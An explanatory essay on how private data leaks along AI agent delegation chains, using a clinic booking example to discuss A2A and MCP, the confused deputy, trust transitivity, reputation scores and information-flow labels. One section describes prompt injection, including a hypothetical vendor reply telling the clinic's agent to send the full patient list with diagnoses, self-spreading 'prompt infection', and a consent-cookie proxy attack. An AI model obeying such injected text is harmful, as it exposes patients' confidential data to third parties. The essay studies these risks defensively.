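# Trust transitivity in multi-agent systems: how data leaks when a trusted agent delegates to an untrusted one

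## How a task and its data pass from one agent to another

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools and exchanging messages. When agent A gives a task to agent B, and B gives part of it to agent C, the three form a delegation chain, and information usually passes along it with the task. A's owner may have good reasons to trust B and may never have heard of C. Trust transitivity is the inference that A can trust C because A trusts B and B trusts C, or the practical effect of treating C as if that were so. It matters for privacy because A can give B information on certain terms, and B can then pass it to C on different terms or with no terms at all.

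*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Whatever the model takes into account at each step has to be in its context, the text it receives as input. Many agents also have a memory, a store from which the surrounding software can load text into the context later. Two agents are linked whenever one can affect what the other does, whether through a message or a shared file. Reid and colleagues treat the boundary a link crosses as the central variable for governance. A company controls the links between its own agents, a contract can cover a link to another company's agent, and a link to an agent on the open web may have no rules governing it.

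Suppose a patient's personal assistant, A, asks a clinic's booking agent, B, for an appointment. The clinic buys its text-message reminders from an outside vendor, which runs its own agent, C. The patient's data consists of six fields: name, phone number, appointment time, diagnosis, insurance number and home address. B uses all six, since the diagnosis determines which doctor the patient sees, the clinic bills the insurer, and the address goes on the registration form. C needs only the name, phone number and appointment time to send a reminder.

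A trust boundary separates the parties a data owner has accepted for a given purpose from everyone else. The patient has accepted the clinic for medical care. A patient who ticks a box for reminders has arguably also accepted that some messaging company will handle their name, phone number and appointment time, but it would be a stretch to read that as permission to tell the company their diagnosis.

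### The two protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, connects an agent to tools and data. The host, the application that runs the model, opens a separate connection to each server, which offers something specific, such as a calendar search. Under MCP's design principles, a server receives only the context it needs, the full conversation stays with the host, and no server can see into another. Since July 2026, each request has been self-contained, carrying the tool's name and arguments. When it announced that version, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But the separation between servers depends on the host, and in a typical agent the model fills in the arguments. If B puts a diagnosis into a calendar search, the request is still valid and the calendar server receives the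 diagnosis.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to one another. The first stable version followed in March 2026. Each agent publishes an agent card, a machine-readable profile that lists its abilities and address. Any agent that finds the card can send its publisher a task without a person having to arrange the handover. More than 150 organisations back the protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The A2A project recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents, and the clinic's system could well use both.

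It is hard to say how many real chains look like the clinic's. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A and has every reason to stress its uptake, lists production uses in finance, supply chains and mobile phones, including Huawei's assistant Celia, which hands long-running tasks to agents inside apps. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare. These accounts can both be true, because some large companies already use the tools for building such chains while many firms have yet to connect their agents at all.

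### One handover, step by step

A begins with B's agent card, which gives B's name, provider, skills and address, and the kind of login B requires. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists no dedicated card field for the other agents that B relies on.

Next A needs a credential, usually a token, which is a string of characters that shows B's server that A is allowed to interact with it. A gets this credential outside the A2A protocol, for instance when the patient logs in to the clinic's website, and then puts it in the header of each request (Red Hat, 2025). The message itself goes in the body of the request.

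A can put plain text, a file, a link or any structured data in that body. Suppose A writes that the patient would like to see someone this week about newly diagnosed epilepsy, and adds the patient's name, phone number, insurance number and address. A could also write in the text that B should not share the diagnosis, and it could attach a formal restriction using an extension, which is an optional addition to the protocol. But under the A2A specification, an agent that does not support a requested extension should ignore it and proceed, unless the agent's own card marks that extension as required. If B did not support the extension, it would make the booking without applying the formal restriction.

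B's software places the message in the model's context and often stores a copy. Pydantic's *fasta2a*, a library for building A2A servers, provides storage for each task with its message history and separate storage for the conversation context, in whatever form suits the agent. B then queries the clinic's calendar and patient records, perhaps over MCP, and the results go into the same context. By the time B has found a slot on Tuesday at 10:30, it holds all six fields and may also hold an old diagnosis from the clinic's files that A never mentioned. Unless a developer has added labels, nothing in the text shows who else may see it.

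B then reads C's card, presents the clinic's own credential for the vendor's service, and writes C a message. It can send three fields or everything. Reid and colleagues found customer-facing systems in which one agent directs a query to a specialist agent and passes on the full original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. That may be a sensible tradeoff within one company, but at the clinic, doing so puts the epilepsy diagnosis on a messaging vendor's servers, where C's software may store it just as B's did.

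A's token should not go further than B. C may still need authority of its own, say to mark the appointment as confirmed in the clinic's calendar. C can then pause the task and ask for authorization, and B can pause its own task in turn, so that the request travels back up the chain until it reaches a person. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes this mechanism and quotes the current draft of A2A, under which the protocol does not define the scope, validity or revocation of the permission that is returned. A more basic limit is that the pause is meant for an agent that lacks authorization. B needs no further credential to paste a diagnosis into a message it is already entitled to send, so the protocol does not require B to pause for the patient's approval.

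At the end, A receives a confirmation for Tuesday at 10:30. One stated goal of the A2A specification is for agents to exchange information without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. This lets companies work together without opening up their systems, but it also means A can complete the exchange with no sign that C exists.

### Judgement, authority and data

Talk of "trusting" an agent runs together three things that can pass down the chain.

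When agent A delegates a task to B and B passes it to C, A or A's owner may take B's choice of C as a reason to consider C reliable. Whether that inference is sound is the subject of a separate literature. A signed agent card does not answer the question, because the signature shows whose card it is but not how its owner handles medical data.

Authority consists of the actions a party's credentials let it take and the records they let it use. It passes when B gives C a token or lets C use B's account. The data itself passes whenever C ends up holding it, by whatever route.

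An agent can receive a task or data without also receiving authority or trust. In an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, a payer asks a bookkeeper agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeper asks a banking agent to execute the transfer. Only the banking agent needs authority over the money. The bookkeeper needs to know that the request came from an authorized payer, and the banking agent needs to know that it came from an authorized bookkeeper. The bookkeeper can therefore pass on the task without ever holding the authority to complete it. In the clinic example, C can hold the patient's diagnosis without authority over the clinic's records, even if A has every reason to think C unreliable.

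### Fetched data and sent data

C can fetch the diagnosis from the clinic's record system, using authority that someone gave C, or B can send it to C in a message.

Suppose the clinic limits what C can fetch by giving it a token that opens only names, phone numbers and appointment times. If C requests a diagnosis, the record system checks the token and rejects the request. This works because every request has to go through the record system.

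Now suppose B includes the diagnosis in its message to C. The record system did make a check, but it made it earlier, when B read the file, and B passed because B is entitled to read it. The record system plays no part in what B does afterwards. C never presents its token, so it makes no difference how narrow the token is. A limit on what C may fetch is a limit on requests from C, and here C has made no request. (The converse holds too. If B sends an impeccable three-field message but C has a token for the whole database, the short message protects very little.)

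Descriptions of the problem often don't distinguish clearly between lending credentials and sending data. The O'Reilly article uses "ghost permissions" for a case in which a finance assistant with access to customer transactions asks a second agent to summarize them. The second agent then works on customer records although no policy ever granted it access. The article doesn't specify whether the assistant lent its credentials or pasted the transactions into the request, and the remedy depends on which it did. The article's main rule, that a subagent should receive fewer permissions than its parent, addresses lent credentials but not pasted records. It also wouldn't help in another of the article's cases, where a charting agent's request to an outside rendering service includes the company's revenue figures, so the service needs no permission to read them. The article's author, who is developing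 a token standard for delegation, also wants each authorization tied to a purpose. That would come closer to preventing such leaks, provided that something checks messages against the purpose before they are sent.

The protocols mostly leave that comparison to developers. A2A's enterprise guidance recommends data minimisation, which means passing on only the data that the recipient needs for its task, but a message that contains more is still valid. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) similarly criticises A2A and MCP for connecting agents without enforcing fine-grained confidentiality or consent. That criticism predates the stable version of A2A, but the additions that the Agentic AI Foundation lists for that version, such as signed agent cards and version negotiation, concern identity and compatibility and don't restrict what a message may contain.

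### The confused deputy

So far, B has shared too much without any prompting. The confused deputy, an older problem in computer security, looks similar but has a different cause. In that problem, a program is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

The name comes from Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To let it write to that file, the engineers had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory, SYSX, which also held the company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL. Users of the compiler could specify a file to receive debugging output, and one user specified (SYSX)BILL. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

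Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, credentials that both identify a thing and authorize its use. Instead of typing the output file's name, the user gives the compiler a capability for that file. A user who has no capability for the billing file therefore cannot designate it as the output.

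Current systems still have this problem. The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance describes a proxy server that uses the same identity with an outside service for every client. Once a user approves the proxy, the browser stores a cookie recording the approval. An attacker then registers a new client with the proxy and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent page, and the attacker receives a code that gives access to the user's account. To prevent this, the proxy must record consent separately for each client.

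A deputy that runs on a language model is easier to confuse, because ordinary prose can mislead it. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. The model receives the developer's instructions and the agent's working material as text in one context, and it can mistake one for the other. The injected text may be in a web page, a document or a reply from another agent. Reid and colleagues describe a form called prompt infection, in which the text causes each agent that reads it to pass it on. They also cite a risk assessment that found 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents.

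At the clinic, C's reply to B might contain an injection claiming that the reminder has failed and that B must send tomorrow's full patient list, with diagnoses, to fix the fault. Only B is allowed to see that list, so if B looks it up and sends it, C has in effect used the clinic's authority, as in Hardy's compiler example. B might instead forward its whole context because a developer built it to, or because the model padded the message with background. In that case, C asked for nothing and nobody misled B. B read the record properly, for the patient's own booking, and the fault lies in what it then included in its message.

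Hardy's remedy works on only one of these. If B held a capability only to this patient's record for this booking, C's demand for the full list would fail. But B needs the patient's diagnosis to choose the doctor, so the diagnosis would still be in B's context when B wrote the reminder request, and the capability would not stop B from including it in the message.

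## Whether trust in one agent justifies trust in the next

Suppose the patient's assistant, A, learns that the clinic's agent, B, uses the vendor's agent, C. A has never dealt with C, but it has good reason to trust B, and B evidently trusts C. Computer scientists debated what follows from this long before agents ran on language models. In a 1996 position paper for a workshop on security protocols, Bruce Christianson and William Harbison argued that very little follows.

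Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, observe that people often assume, and sometimes claim to prove, that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. They object that this rule would let B add to A's trust assumptions without A's explicit consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. They call this unintensional transitivity, spelled with an s because in logic a statement is intensional if its truth depends on how someone represents the world as well as on how the world is. For example, a patient might trust "the clinic's reminder service" and distrust a certain marketing firm without realising that they are the same company. If trust is intensional in this way, a fact about B and C that A has never considered can't by itself make it true that A trusts C.

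Christianson and Harbison also argue that supposed proofs that trust is transitive usually need logical assumptions that are hard to accept, and that people confuse trust with other notions that are transitive. Christianson (2013) develops both points in detail in *Living in an Impossible World*.

### What Christianson means by trust

For Christianson, A trusts B when A believes that B's actions will respect A's interests, or at least commits to behaving as if they will, while accepting that B might act otherwise and harm A. Trust therefore requires risk, which he illustrates with an example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum: someone who shares a room with a psychopath shackled to the wall may feel safe, but not because they trust the psychopath. People take such risks online because they would otherwise have to forgo the transaction. So, other things being equal, a system is better if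 it requires less trust from its users.

Christianson separates reliance from trust. If A relies on B for a reminder and B relies on C, then A relies on C, whether or not A knows it. But reliance can carry little risk when A can check the result. In Christianson's example, only Bob can issue a security certificate, and he relies on Carol to run the tests for it. The tests are public, so Alice can repeat them herself. The clinic's patient can easily check that a reminder arrived, but has no comparable way to check whether C kept a copy of their diagnosis.

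Trust also differs from a belief that someone is trustworthy. A could believe C is entirely trustworthy and have no dealings with it, or trust C without believing it trustworthy, perhaps because an insurer would cover the loss. Trust differs, too, from a belief in jurisdiction, which is the power to make something true by announcing it. When the clinic's system announces that the appointment is at 10:30, the announcement sets the time. The patient can accept that power without believing what the clinic says about its vendor.

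### The proof that fails

To test transitivity, Christianson models trust as a rule for forming beliefs. A trusts B about a statement X if believing that B says X would lead A to believe X. The attempted proof has three assumptions: A trusts B about X, A believes that B trusts C about X, and A believes that C says X. The conclusion to be proved is that A believes X.

The argument is that if B knew, as A does, that C says X, B would believe X because B trusts C. A considers B competent on the matter, which means A believes whatever it thinks B believes. So A believes X.

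The argument must be flawed, because it never uses the assumption that B is honest and would work just as well if B were a liar. Christianson finds the flaw in the step where A imagines B's reaction. A knows what C said to A, but how B would interpret the same words depends on what B and C have arranged between them, and A may know nothing about that.

His counterexample, adapted from the earlier paper, involves a cryptographic key. Carol holds the backup copy of Bob's key and is about to lose power while Bob is offline. She can broadcast the key, so that Bob still has access to it, or destroy it, so that nobody else gets it. Bob's security policy specifies which she should do, but Alice hasn't seen the policy. Carol then asks Alice to pass Bob a message stating that his key is a certain string of characters. Alice believes it, but Bob understands the message to mean that Carol has destroyed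 the key. Bob has told Alice nothing, so he hasn't betrayed her trust, and Carol has been honest with Bob, but Alice still has a false belief.

A similar result could occur at the clinic without deceit. Suppose the clinic's contract with the vendor defines "delivered" as accepted by the phone network, and B reads C's status reports that way. If A received the same report, it would reasonably conclude that the message had reached the patient's phone.

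This shows that A's trust in C doesn't follow logically from A's trust in B and B's trust in C. Transitivity could still be a good rule of thumb, because A might usually be right to believe C. Someone who hires a plumber on a friend's advice relies on this rule without claiming to have a proof.

Christianson's worry about control is more relevant to delegation. If trust were automatically transitive, B could decide to trust an attacker and A would then trust the attacker too. If B didn't disclose its choices, A might find out only after the damage was done. He calls this promiscuous transitivity, and his main example is the system people use to get each other's public keys. A user asks a certification authority for a stranger's key, that authority asks the one above it, and so on until the request reaches an authority that has the key. The system's assumptions ultimately require every user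 to trust every authority in the tree, which Christianson considers hopelessly risky. He leaves A free to extend its trust further, but objects to B doing so on A's behalf.

B could disclose whom it trusts, but Christianson points out that it may have good reasons to refuse, since a company's trust assumptions reveal a lot about it. He thinks systems can work around this because the parties don't have to agree on why a precaution is necessary, as long as each has its own reason to want it. For example, the patient may want the three-field reminder to avoid embarrassment, while the clinic may want it to avoid a lawsuit, and neither has to tell the vendor that they distrust it.

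### Transitive in effect

*Transitive Trust*, an undated lecture slide by the security researcher Steven Bellovin, appears to contradict all this. Bellovin writes that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it. He concludes that a network of such relationships is only as secure as its weakest link, and he gives "single sign-on" as today's name for transitive trust. With single sign-on, a website accepts a login that another company has checked, so a mistake by that company can let an intruder in.

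The disagreement is mostly about the word. Bellovin's point concerns exposure: once B has sent C the diagnosis, C can leak it, whatever A believes about C. Christianson and Harbison are asking what A has consented to and what it has grounds to believe. Both can be right, and then A is in the uncomfortable position of bearing the risks of trusting C without having the grounds for it. (Authority can come loose in much the same way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses "transitive delegation problem" for actions that carry a valid credential but have lost their connection to what the user authorised.)

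Even if a careless vendor is the weakest link in the chain, it can expose only the data it holds. If B sends C three fields, a breach at C exposes only those three, so B's message partly determines how much A has at stake in C's conduct.

Clarke, Christianson and Xiao (2013), in *Trust*, propose a relationship, written "trust" followed by an asterisk, that lets A deal with C while trusting only B. B guarantees C's conduct to A, and if C defaults, B pays A an agreed forfeit, whether or not C ever compensates B. Every promise is between neighbours, so the chain can be any length and A needn't know who C is. This suits the uses they have in mind, such as spam-free email and shared computing, and would also suit a clinic's reminder that is never delivered. It works much less well for a leaked diagnosis, because the patient would first have to discover the leak, and no payment makes the information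 private again. A large enough forfeit might still give the clinic a reason to send C less information.

### Trusting a recommendation

Other researchers treat transitivity as a normal feature of trust, within limits. *LLM4Trust* (2026), on using language models to evaluate trust, lists "conditional transitivity" and variation by context among the basic properties of trust. The philosopher Mark Alfano goes further in *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* (2015), suggesting that trust, when it functions as it should, is both transitive and symmetric, so that each party trusts the other. Alfano's *The Topology of Communities of Trust* acknowledges that few communities meet this ideal and that those tend to be small, with as few as three members. The patient's assistant and the messaging vendor have no information about each other, so they do not form such a community.

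The computer scientist Audun Jøsang distinguishes functional trust (trust in someone to do a task) from referral trust (trust in them to recommend others who do it). A patient may trust their family doctor to recommend a heart surgeon without wanting the doctor to operate. For trust to pass along a chain, the last link must be functional trust, every earlier link must be referral trust, and all of them must concern the same task.

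The clinic's chain doesn't clearly meet these conditions. A trusts B to book appointments, but it would need a separate reason to trust B's choice of messaging vendors. Even if A had such a reason, the clinic probably chose C for its price and delivery record, so the clinic's recommendation covers little beyond sending messages.

Christianson has an example in which the conditions hold and the conclusion is still false. Bob trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob honestly recommends Carol, whose service has been excellent. But Carol has been taking special care because she would like to go out with Bob, and Alice gets a worse deal. The same thing could happen to the patient, because the clinic pays the vendor and could cancel its contract, while the patient pays the vendor nothing.

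Jøsang's subjective logic puts numbers on these judgements. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Uncertainty measures missing evidence, so an agent that has never seen C at work has an uncertainty of 1 about C. To get A's opinion of C, Jøsang's discounting rule multiplies B's belief and disbelief in C by A's belief in B as a recommender. A's uncertainty about C is the sum of A's disbelief in B, A's uncertainty about B, and B's uncertainty about C multiplied by A's belief in B.

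| | A's opinion of B as a recommender | B's opinion of C | A's resulting opinion of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Disbelief | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |

On these figures, A has less belief in C than B has, and nearly twice the uncertainty. If A were sure that B was a liar, A would be completely uncertain about C, since a liar's praise is no evidence that C is bad. Belief falls quickly as the chain gets longer. With a belief of 0.9 at every link, A's belief in the last agent would be about 0.59 after five links and 0.35 after ten.

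The logic turns an opinion into a probability by multiplying the uncertainty by the base rate and adding the result to the belief. The base rate is how often agents of this kind perform well in general. With a base rate of 0.5, A's estimate for C is 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.19, or 0.815, and B's is 0.85. With a base rate of 0.9, A's estimate is 0.891 and B's is 0.890, so A's is slightly higher even though A has less evidence. The less evidence A has about C, the more its estimate depends on what it assumes about vendors in general.

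### Reputation among strangers

Jøsang's rule works only if A already knows someone who knows C. Reputation systems are meant to replace that personal introduction with everyone's combined ratings. A well-known example comes from file-sharing networks, where anonymous users were spreading fake files. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a way to give each participant, or peer, a single global trust value that reflects its history of uploads.

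The algorithm scales each peer's ratings of the peers it has dealt with so that they add up to 1. It then assumes that trust is transitive, as *Extending Eigentrust with the Max-Plus Algebra* (2019) notes. Suppose A gives B a weight of 0.75 and D a weight of 0.25, while B gives C 0.4 and D gives C 0.8. A's indirect trust in C is then 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. Repeating the calculation brings in acquaintances of acquaintances, until the values stop changing and no longer depend on which peer is asking. The final values t satisfy t = Sᵀt, where S is the matrix of scaled ratings. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes a version that also mixes in the starting values at each round, in a proportion set by a damping factor of around 0.85.

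EigenTrust's ratings add up to 1, so a peer's rating shows only how it compares with the others. According to *Web3Recommend* (2023), EigenTrust also needs a group of peers known to be trustworthy at the outset, and an attacker can raise its standing by creating fake identities.

Developers are now building similar systems for AI agents. ERC-8004, the subject of *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), is a blockchain standard with separate registries for agents' identities, their reputations and independent checks of their work. It is meant to operate between protocols such as A2A and the payment system, with stronger checks where more is at stake. *TrustFlow* (2026) passes reputation from agent to agent by topic, on the grounds that a single score is too coarse. That would help with one of Jøsang's conditions, since a vendor's reputation for sending texts would no longer count for everything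 else it does.

### What the number can decide

A's opinion of C, with its belief of 0.72, is an estimate of how reliably C will send a reminder. If A's owner has set a minimum of 0.7 for that job, A can reasonably let the reminder go ahead. But A can't use this estimate, however high, to decide whether C may hold the diagnosis.

C needs the phone number to send a text, so sharing it benefits the patient, and an estimate of C's reliability helps to show whether that benefit is worth the risk. The reminder works equally well without the diagnosis, so sharing the diagnosis would add a risk of misuse, however small, without benefiting the patient. A can conclude this without knowing C's reliability score, and even a perfect score wouldn't mean that the patient had given permission.

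A would do better to ask for a trust score that measures how reliably C keeps medical information confidential, but B is unlikely to have much evidence on this. B sees delivery reports, and would probably never hear about it if C's staff read the messages or C sold them. An honest opinion from B would therefore be close to pure uncertainty, and discounting it would leave A with pure uncertainty too. A's estimate would then be whatever base rate it started with. EigenTrust has an advantage here because someone who downloads a fake file can usually discover that it is fake and lower the uploader's rating.

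Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, come closer to what A needs. They treat reputation as a public record of past conduct and trust as a private threshold that the delegating agent sets for each task, so an agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short when the stakes are high. They also observe that tasks requiring a lot of background information expose more private data, while a task that needs little can go to a less trusted agent. For the clinic, this suggests shifting some effort from rating C to giving it a job that requires less trust.

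### Scores that cross a company boundary

The calculation above also assumed that B can send A a score of 0.8 and that A will know what it means. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, a workshop paper mainly about users whose tasks a security system has halted, doubt that trust scores keep their meaning when one agent passes them to another. Their score is an agent's confidence that an action matches what its user wanted. After reading months of the patient's messages, A might be 95% confident that the patient wants text reminders. A can easily attach that figure to a credential, but the agent that receives it won't have the messages or know how A weighed them.

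The clinic's agent then has three options. It can accept the score without checking it, and so rely on a judgement that another company's software made under different norms. It can try to redo the judgement, which takes a lot of work and is often impossible without the patient's original words. Or it can receive the evidence along with the score, but that would copy private conversations into another company's system, so a check meant to protect the patient would leak their data.

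Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a bare score is worse than no score if the recipient naively trusts it, because the absence of a score at least signals that the recipient must make its own assessment. They recommend that protocols either send a cryptographic summary of the evidence, if one can be devised that doesn't reveal the evidence, or omit the score.

They suggest that transferring this kind of trust between companies without the underlying data may be impossible in principle, but they state clearly that this is a conjecture. They offer no experiment to support their claim that engineers tend to treat unverifiable scores as fact, so it is an impression, though a believable one.

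One objection is that people can use a 70% chance of rain without seeing the forecaster's data, because they can compare past forecasts with the weather, and a clinic could keep a similar record of A's scores. Bhatia and Neuman reply that nobody can observe what a user really wanted, and that feedback afterwards mostly measures what people will put up with. The conjecture therefore depends heavily on their view of intent. That view seems right for a vague request such as "sort out my appointments", but less so for a text reminder, since someone can just ask the patient. It also doesn't apply neatly to B's opinion of C as a sender of messages. A can check whether reminders arrive, so after a few hundred of them it could work out for itself how reliable B's 0.8 was.

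## What theory says about data passed down a chain

B decides what C receives, whatever A thinks of C. A therefore wants to let B use the diagnosis without letting B pass it on. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gave this problem its name. In the paper, a customer runs a service, a program that someone else owns, and has to give it some data. The service may do its job badly, which the results will show, or leak the data to its owner, usually without leaving any sign.

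The service could pass the data to its owner by keeping it in memory until the owner's next call, writing it to a file the owner can open, or sending the owner a message. It could also encode the data in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. Lampson thought that even a strictly formatted bill could carry a few bits or tens of bits. The service could also vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program could read the variations as a signal. Lampson calls this a covert channel, because nobody designed it to carry information.

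A confined program must remember nothing between calls, and the simplest way to confine it further is to forbid it from calling any other program. Lampson considers that impractical because almost every program needs the operating system. Under his alternative, which he calls transitivity, any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. So the restriction passes down the chain, whereas in the arguments about trust, A's confidence was supposed to pass down it.

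The clinic's agent breaks these rules in its ordinary work because it stores conversations and calls a vendor that the patient has never assessed and the clinic can't confine. Another of Lampson's rules, masking, is more practical here. It lets the caller determine what goes into the channels a service legitimately uses. For example, A could write the reminder with a blank for the time, and B would only fill in the blank.

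### Controlling where information flows

Access control can't do this job because, like the clinic's record system, it doesn't control what a permitted reader does next. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) criticizes the systems of its day for controlling immediate access to a file and relying on programs to be trustworthy after that. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, add that people in a small system can avoid giving data to code they don't trust. In a large one, they would have to trust all the code that the data might ever reach, which is the same exposure that Bellovin described.

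Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the label wherever the data goes. In Denning's model, the label is a security class. A flow relation specifies which classes may flow into which others, and a combining rule gives the class of anything derived from two sources. In one of her examples, which has medical, financial and criminal records, medical information may go only to places cleared for it, and a document that combines medical and financial information may go only to places cleared for both. The classes form a lattice, so any two of them have a single least restrictive class that can hold information from both.

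Denning requires permitted flow to be transitive. If a program may copy *a* to *b* and then *b* to *c*, forbidding it to copy *a* straight to *c* would be pointless. To keep the diagnosis from C, the clinic therefore has to block either the flow to B or the flow from B to C, and it can't block the first because B needs the diagnosis to choose a doctor. In two early systems that Denning describes, each program had a single class and could write only to places where everything it was cleared to read could also go. That rule would stop B from sending C the diagnosis, but it would also stop B from sending C a phone number.

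Labelling each item separately is less drastic, but it is also difficult under Denning's definition of a flow. Information flows from one item to another whenever the first affects the value of the second, even if nobody copies anything. Denning calls a flow implicit when it happens through a condition, as in "if *a* is 0, set *b* to 0". The clinic has an implicit flow because the diagnosis determines the doctor, and the doctor's timetable determines the appointment. If the epilepsy specialist sees patients only on Tuesday mornings, "Tuesday at 10:30" reveals something about the diagnosis, so strictly speaking the time should carry the medical label too.

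*Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes how a compiler can check a program for such flows before it runs and prove that the program's supposedly nonconfidential results don't depend on confidential input. This works because the compiler can examine each statement. A language model has no statement that puts the diagnosis into the message, and anything in its context might affect anything it writes. The safe assumption is that each message carries the labels of everything the model has read, which brings back the problem with the phone number.

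### Labelling the clinic's six fields

Myers and Liskov let the people whose data it is set the rules. Each label names one or more owners and, for each owner, the readers that owner allows. The patient and the clinic might choose these labels:

| Field | Owner | Readers the owner allows |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Patient | Patient, clinic, vendor |
| Phone number | Patient | Patient, clinic, vendor |
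| Appointment time | Clinic | Patient, clinic, vendor |
| Diagnosis | Patient | Patient, clinic |
| Insurance number | Patient | Patient, clinic, insurer |
| Home address | Patient | Patient, clinic |

When a program combines two items, the result keeps every owner's restrictions, so only readers whom all the owners allow may see it. Suppose B writes "epilepsy review, Tuesday at 10:30". The clinic owns the time and allows the vendor to read it, but the patient owns the diagnosis and doesn't. The patient and the clinic are the only readers both owners allow, so B may not send this message to C. A combination can have fewer readers than either of its parts. If B puts the phone number and the insurance number in one note, neither the vendor nor the insurer may read it, though each may read one of the numbers.

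An owner may relax its own part of a label by adding readers. The clinic can add readers for the appointment time but not for the diagnosis, because it is only a reader of the diagnosis, not an owner. Only the patient, or a program acting with the patient's authority, as A might, can add the vendor as a reader of the diagnosis.

Myers and Liskov illustrate this with a medical study. A small extraction program, acting with the patients' authority, removes identifying details from their records and gives the result to the researchers under a new label. The researchers then let an outside statistics package read the data but not release it. The study relaxes a label four times, each time on the authority of the owner concerned.

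The clinic could copy the extraction program. A few lines of ordinary code, acting with the patient's authority, could take the finished booking and release the name, phone number and time to the vendor. This would also deal with the implicit flow, since the patient would have knowingly accepted whatever a Tuesday appointment reveals. The patient would have to trust that code, which someone can read, but wouldn't have to trust B's model to leave things out.

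All this depends on the computers that handle the data enforcing the labels. Myers and Liskov assume a trusted platform that does this, but the patient has no way to make the vendor run one. In their later article, *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, they acknowledge that information-flow control has been difficult to put into practice. Developers have since built label-tracking systems for AI agents.

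### Contextual integrity

A label specifies who may read the phone number, but not what they may do with it. The vendor could use it to advertise a pharmacy without breaking the rules in the table. Contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 article, covers this case. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, summarise the theory as judging a disclosure by whether it suits its context, and not by secrecy alone. The usual test describes a flow by five parameters:

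| Parameter | Diagnosis, A to B | Phone number, B to C | Diagnosis, B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Patient's assistant | Clinic's agent | Clinic's agent |
| Recipient | Clinic's agent | Vendor's agent | Vendor's agent |
| Subject | Patient | Patient | Patient |
| Type of data | Diagnosis | Phone number | Diagnosis |
| Terms of transfer | In confidence, for medical care | Only to send a reminder | None that the patient accepted |
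| Judgement | Proper | Proper | Improper |

The diagnosis is equally sensitive in both columns where it appears, but the sender, recipient and terms differ. If C belonged to an ambulance service and the patient had just had a seizure, the last flow would also be proper. If the vendor used the phone number for advertising, the flow in the middle column would become improper, even though only the terms had changed.

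Someone has to supply the theory's norms, and people will disagree about some of them. If a clinic is called "Northside Epilepsy Centre", many patients would want the reminder to name it so that they know where to go, but others would be horrified. Lahjouji and Colaco also cite a warning that researchers often apply contextual integrity to language models in ways that depart from Nissenbaum's theory. A recent adaptation for chains, Task-Graph Contextual Integrity, is meant to account for handovers after the first.

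### Authorization across the whole workflow

A clinic could check each step and still get the wrong overall result. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) argues that authorization is a property of the whole workflow in these systems. Tallam models the workflow as a graph in which each node is an action, such as retrieving or combining data, and each arrow shows data moving from one action to the next. One function returns "allow" or "deny" for a given party, resource and time. Another returns the permissions that one party passes to another at a given time.

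Tallam identifies three problems that would remain even if nobody could trick an agent with a prompt injection. One is transitive delegation, where the system has to work out what authority each agent has when it acts for someone further up the chain. If C inherited all of the patient's authority, it could do far too much, but with only its own, it might be unable to confirm the appointment. Tallam wants authority that never grows along the chain and that someone can revoke at any point. C would need the patient's permission to get access, but that permission alone would not be enough.

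Aggregation inference happens when an agent combines permitted pieces of data that together reveal something forbidden. If the vendor also sends reminders for a pharmacy and a driving-licence office, three harmless texts to the same number might together suggest epilepsy. Tallam considers this problem unsolved in general, partly because nobody can specify in advance what a neural network will infer from its inputs. Experimenters have since measured such inferences.

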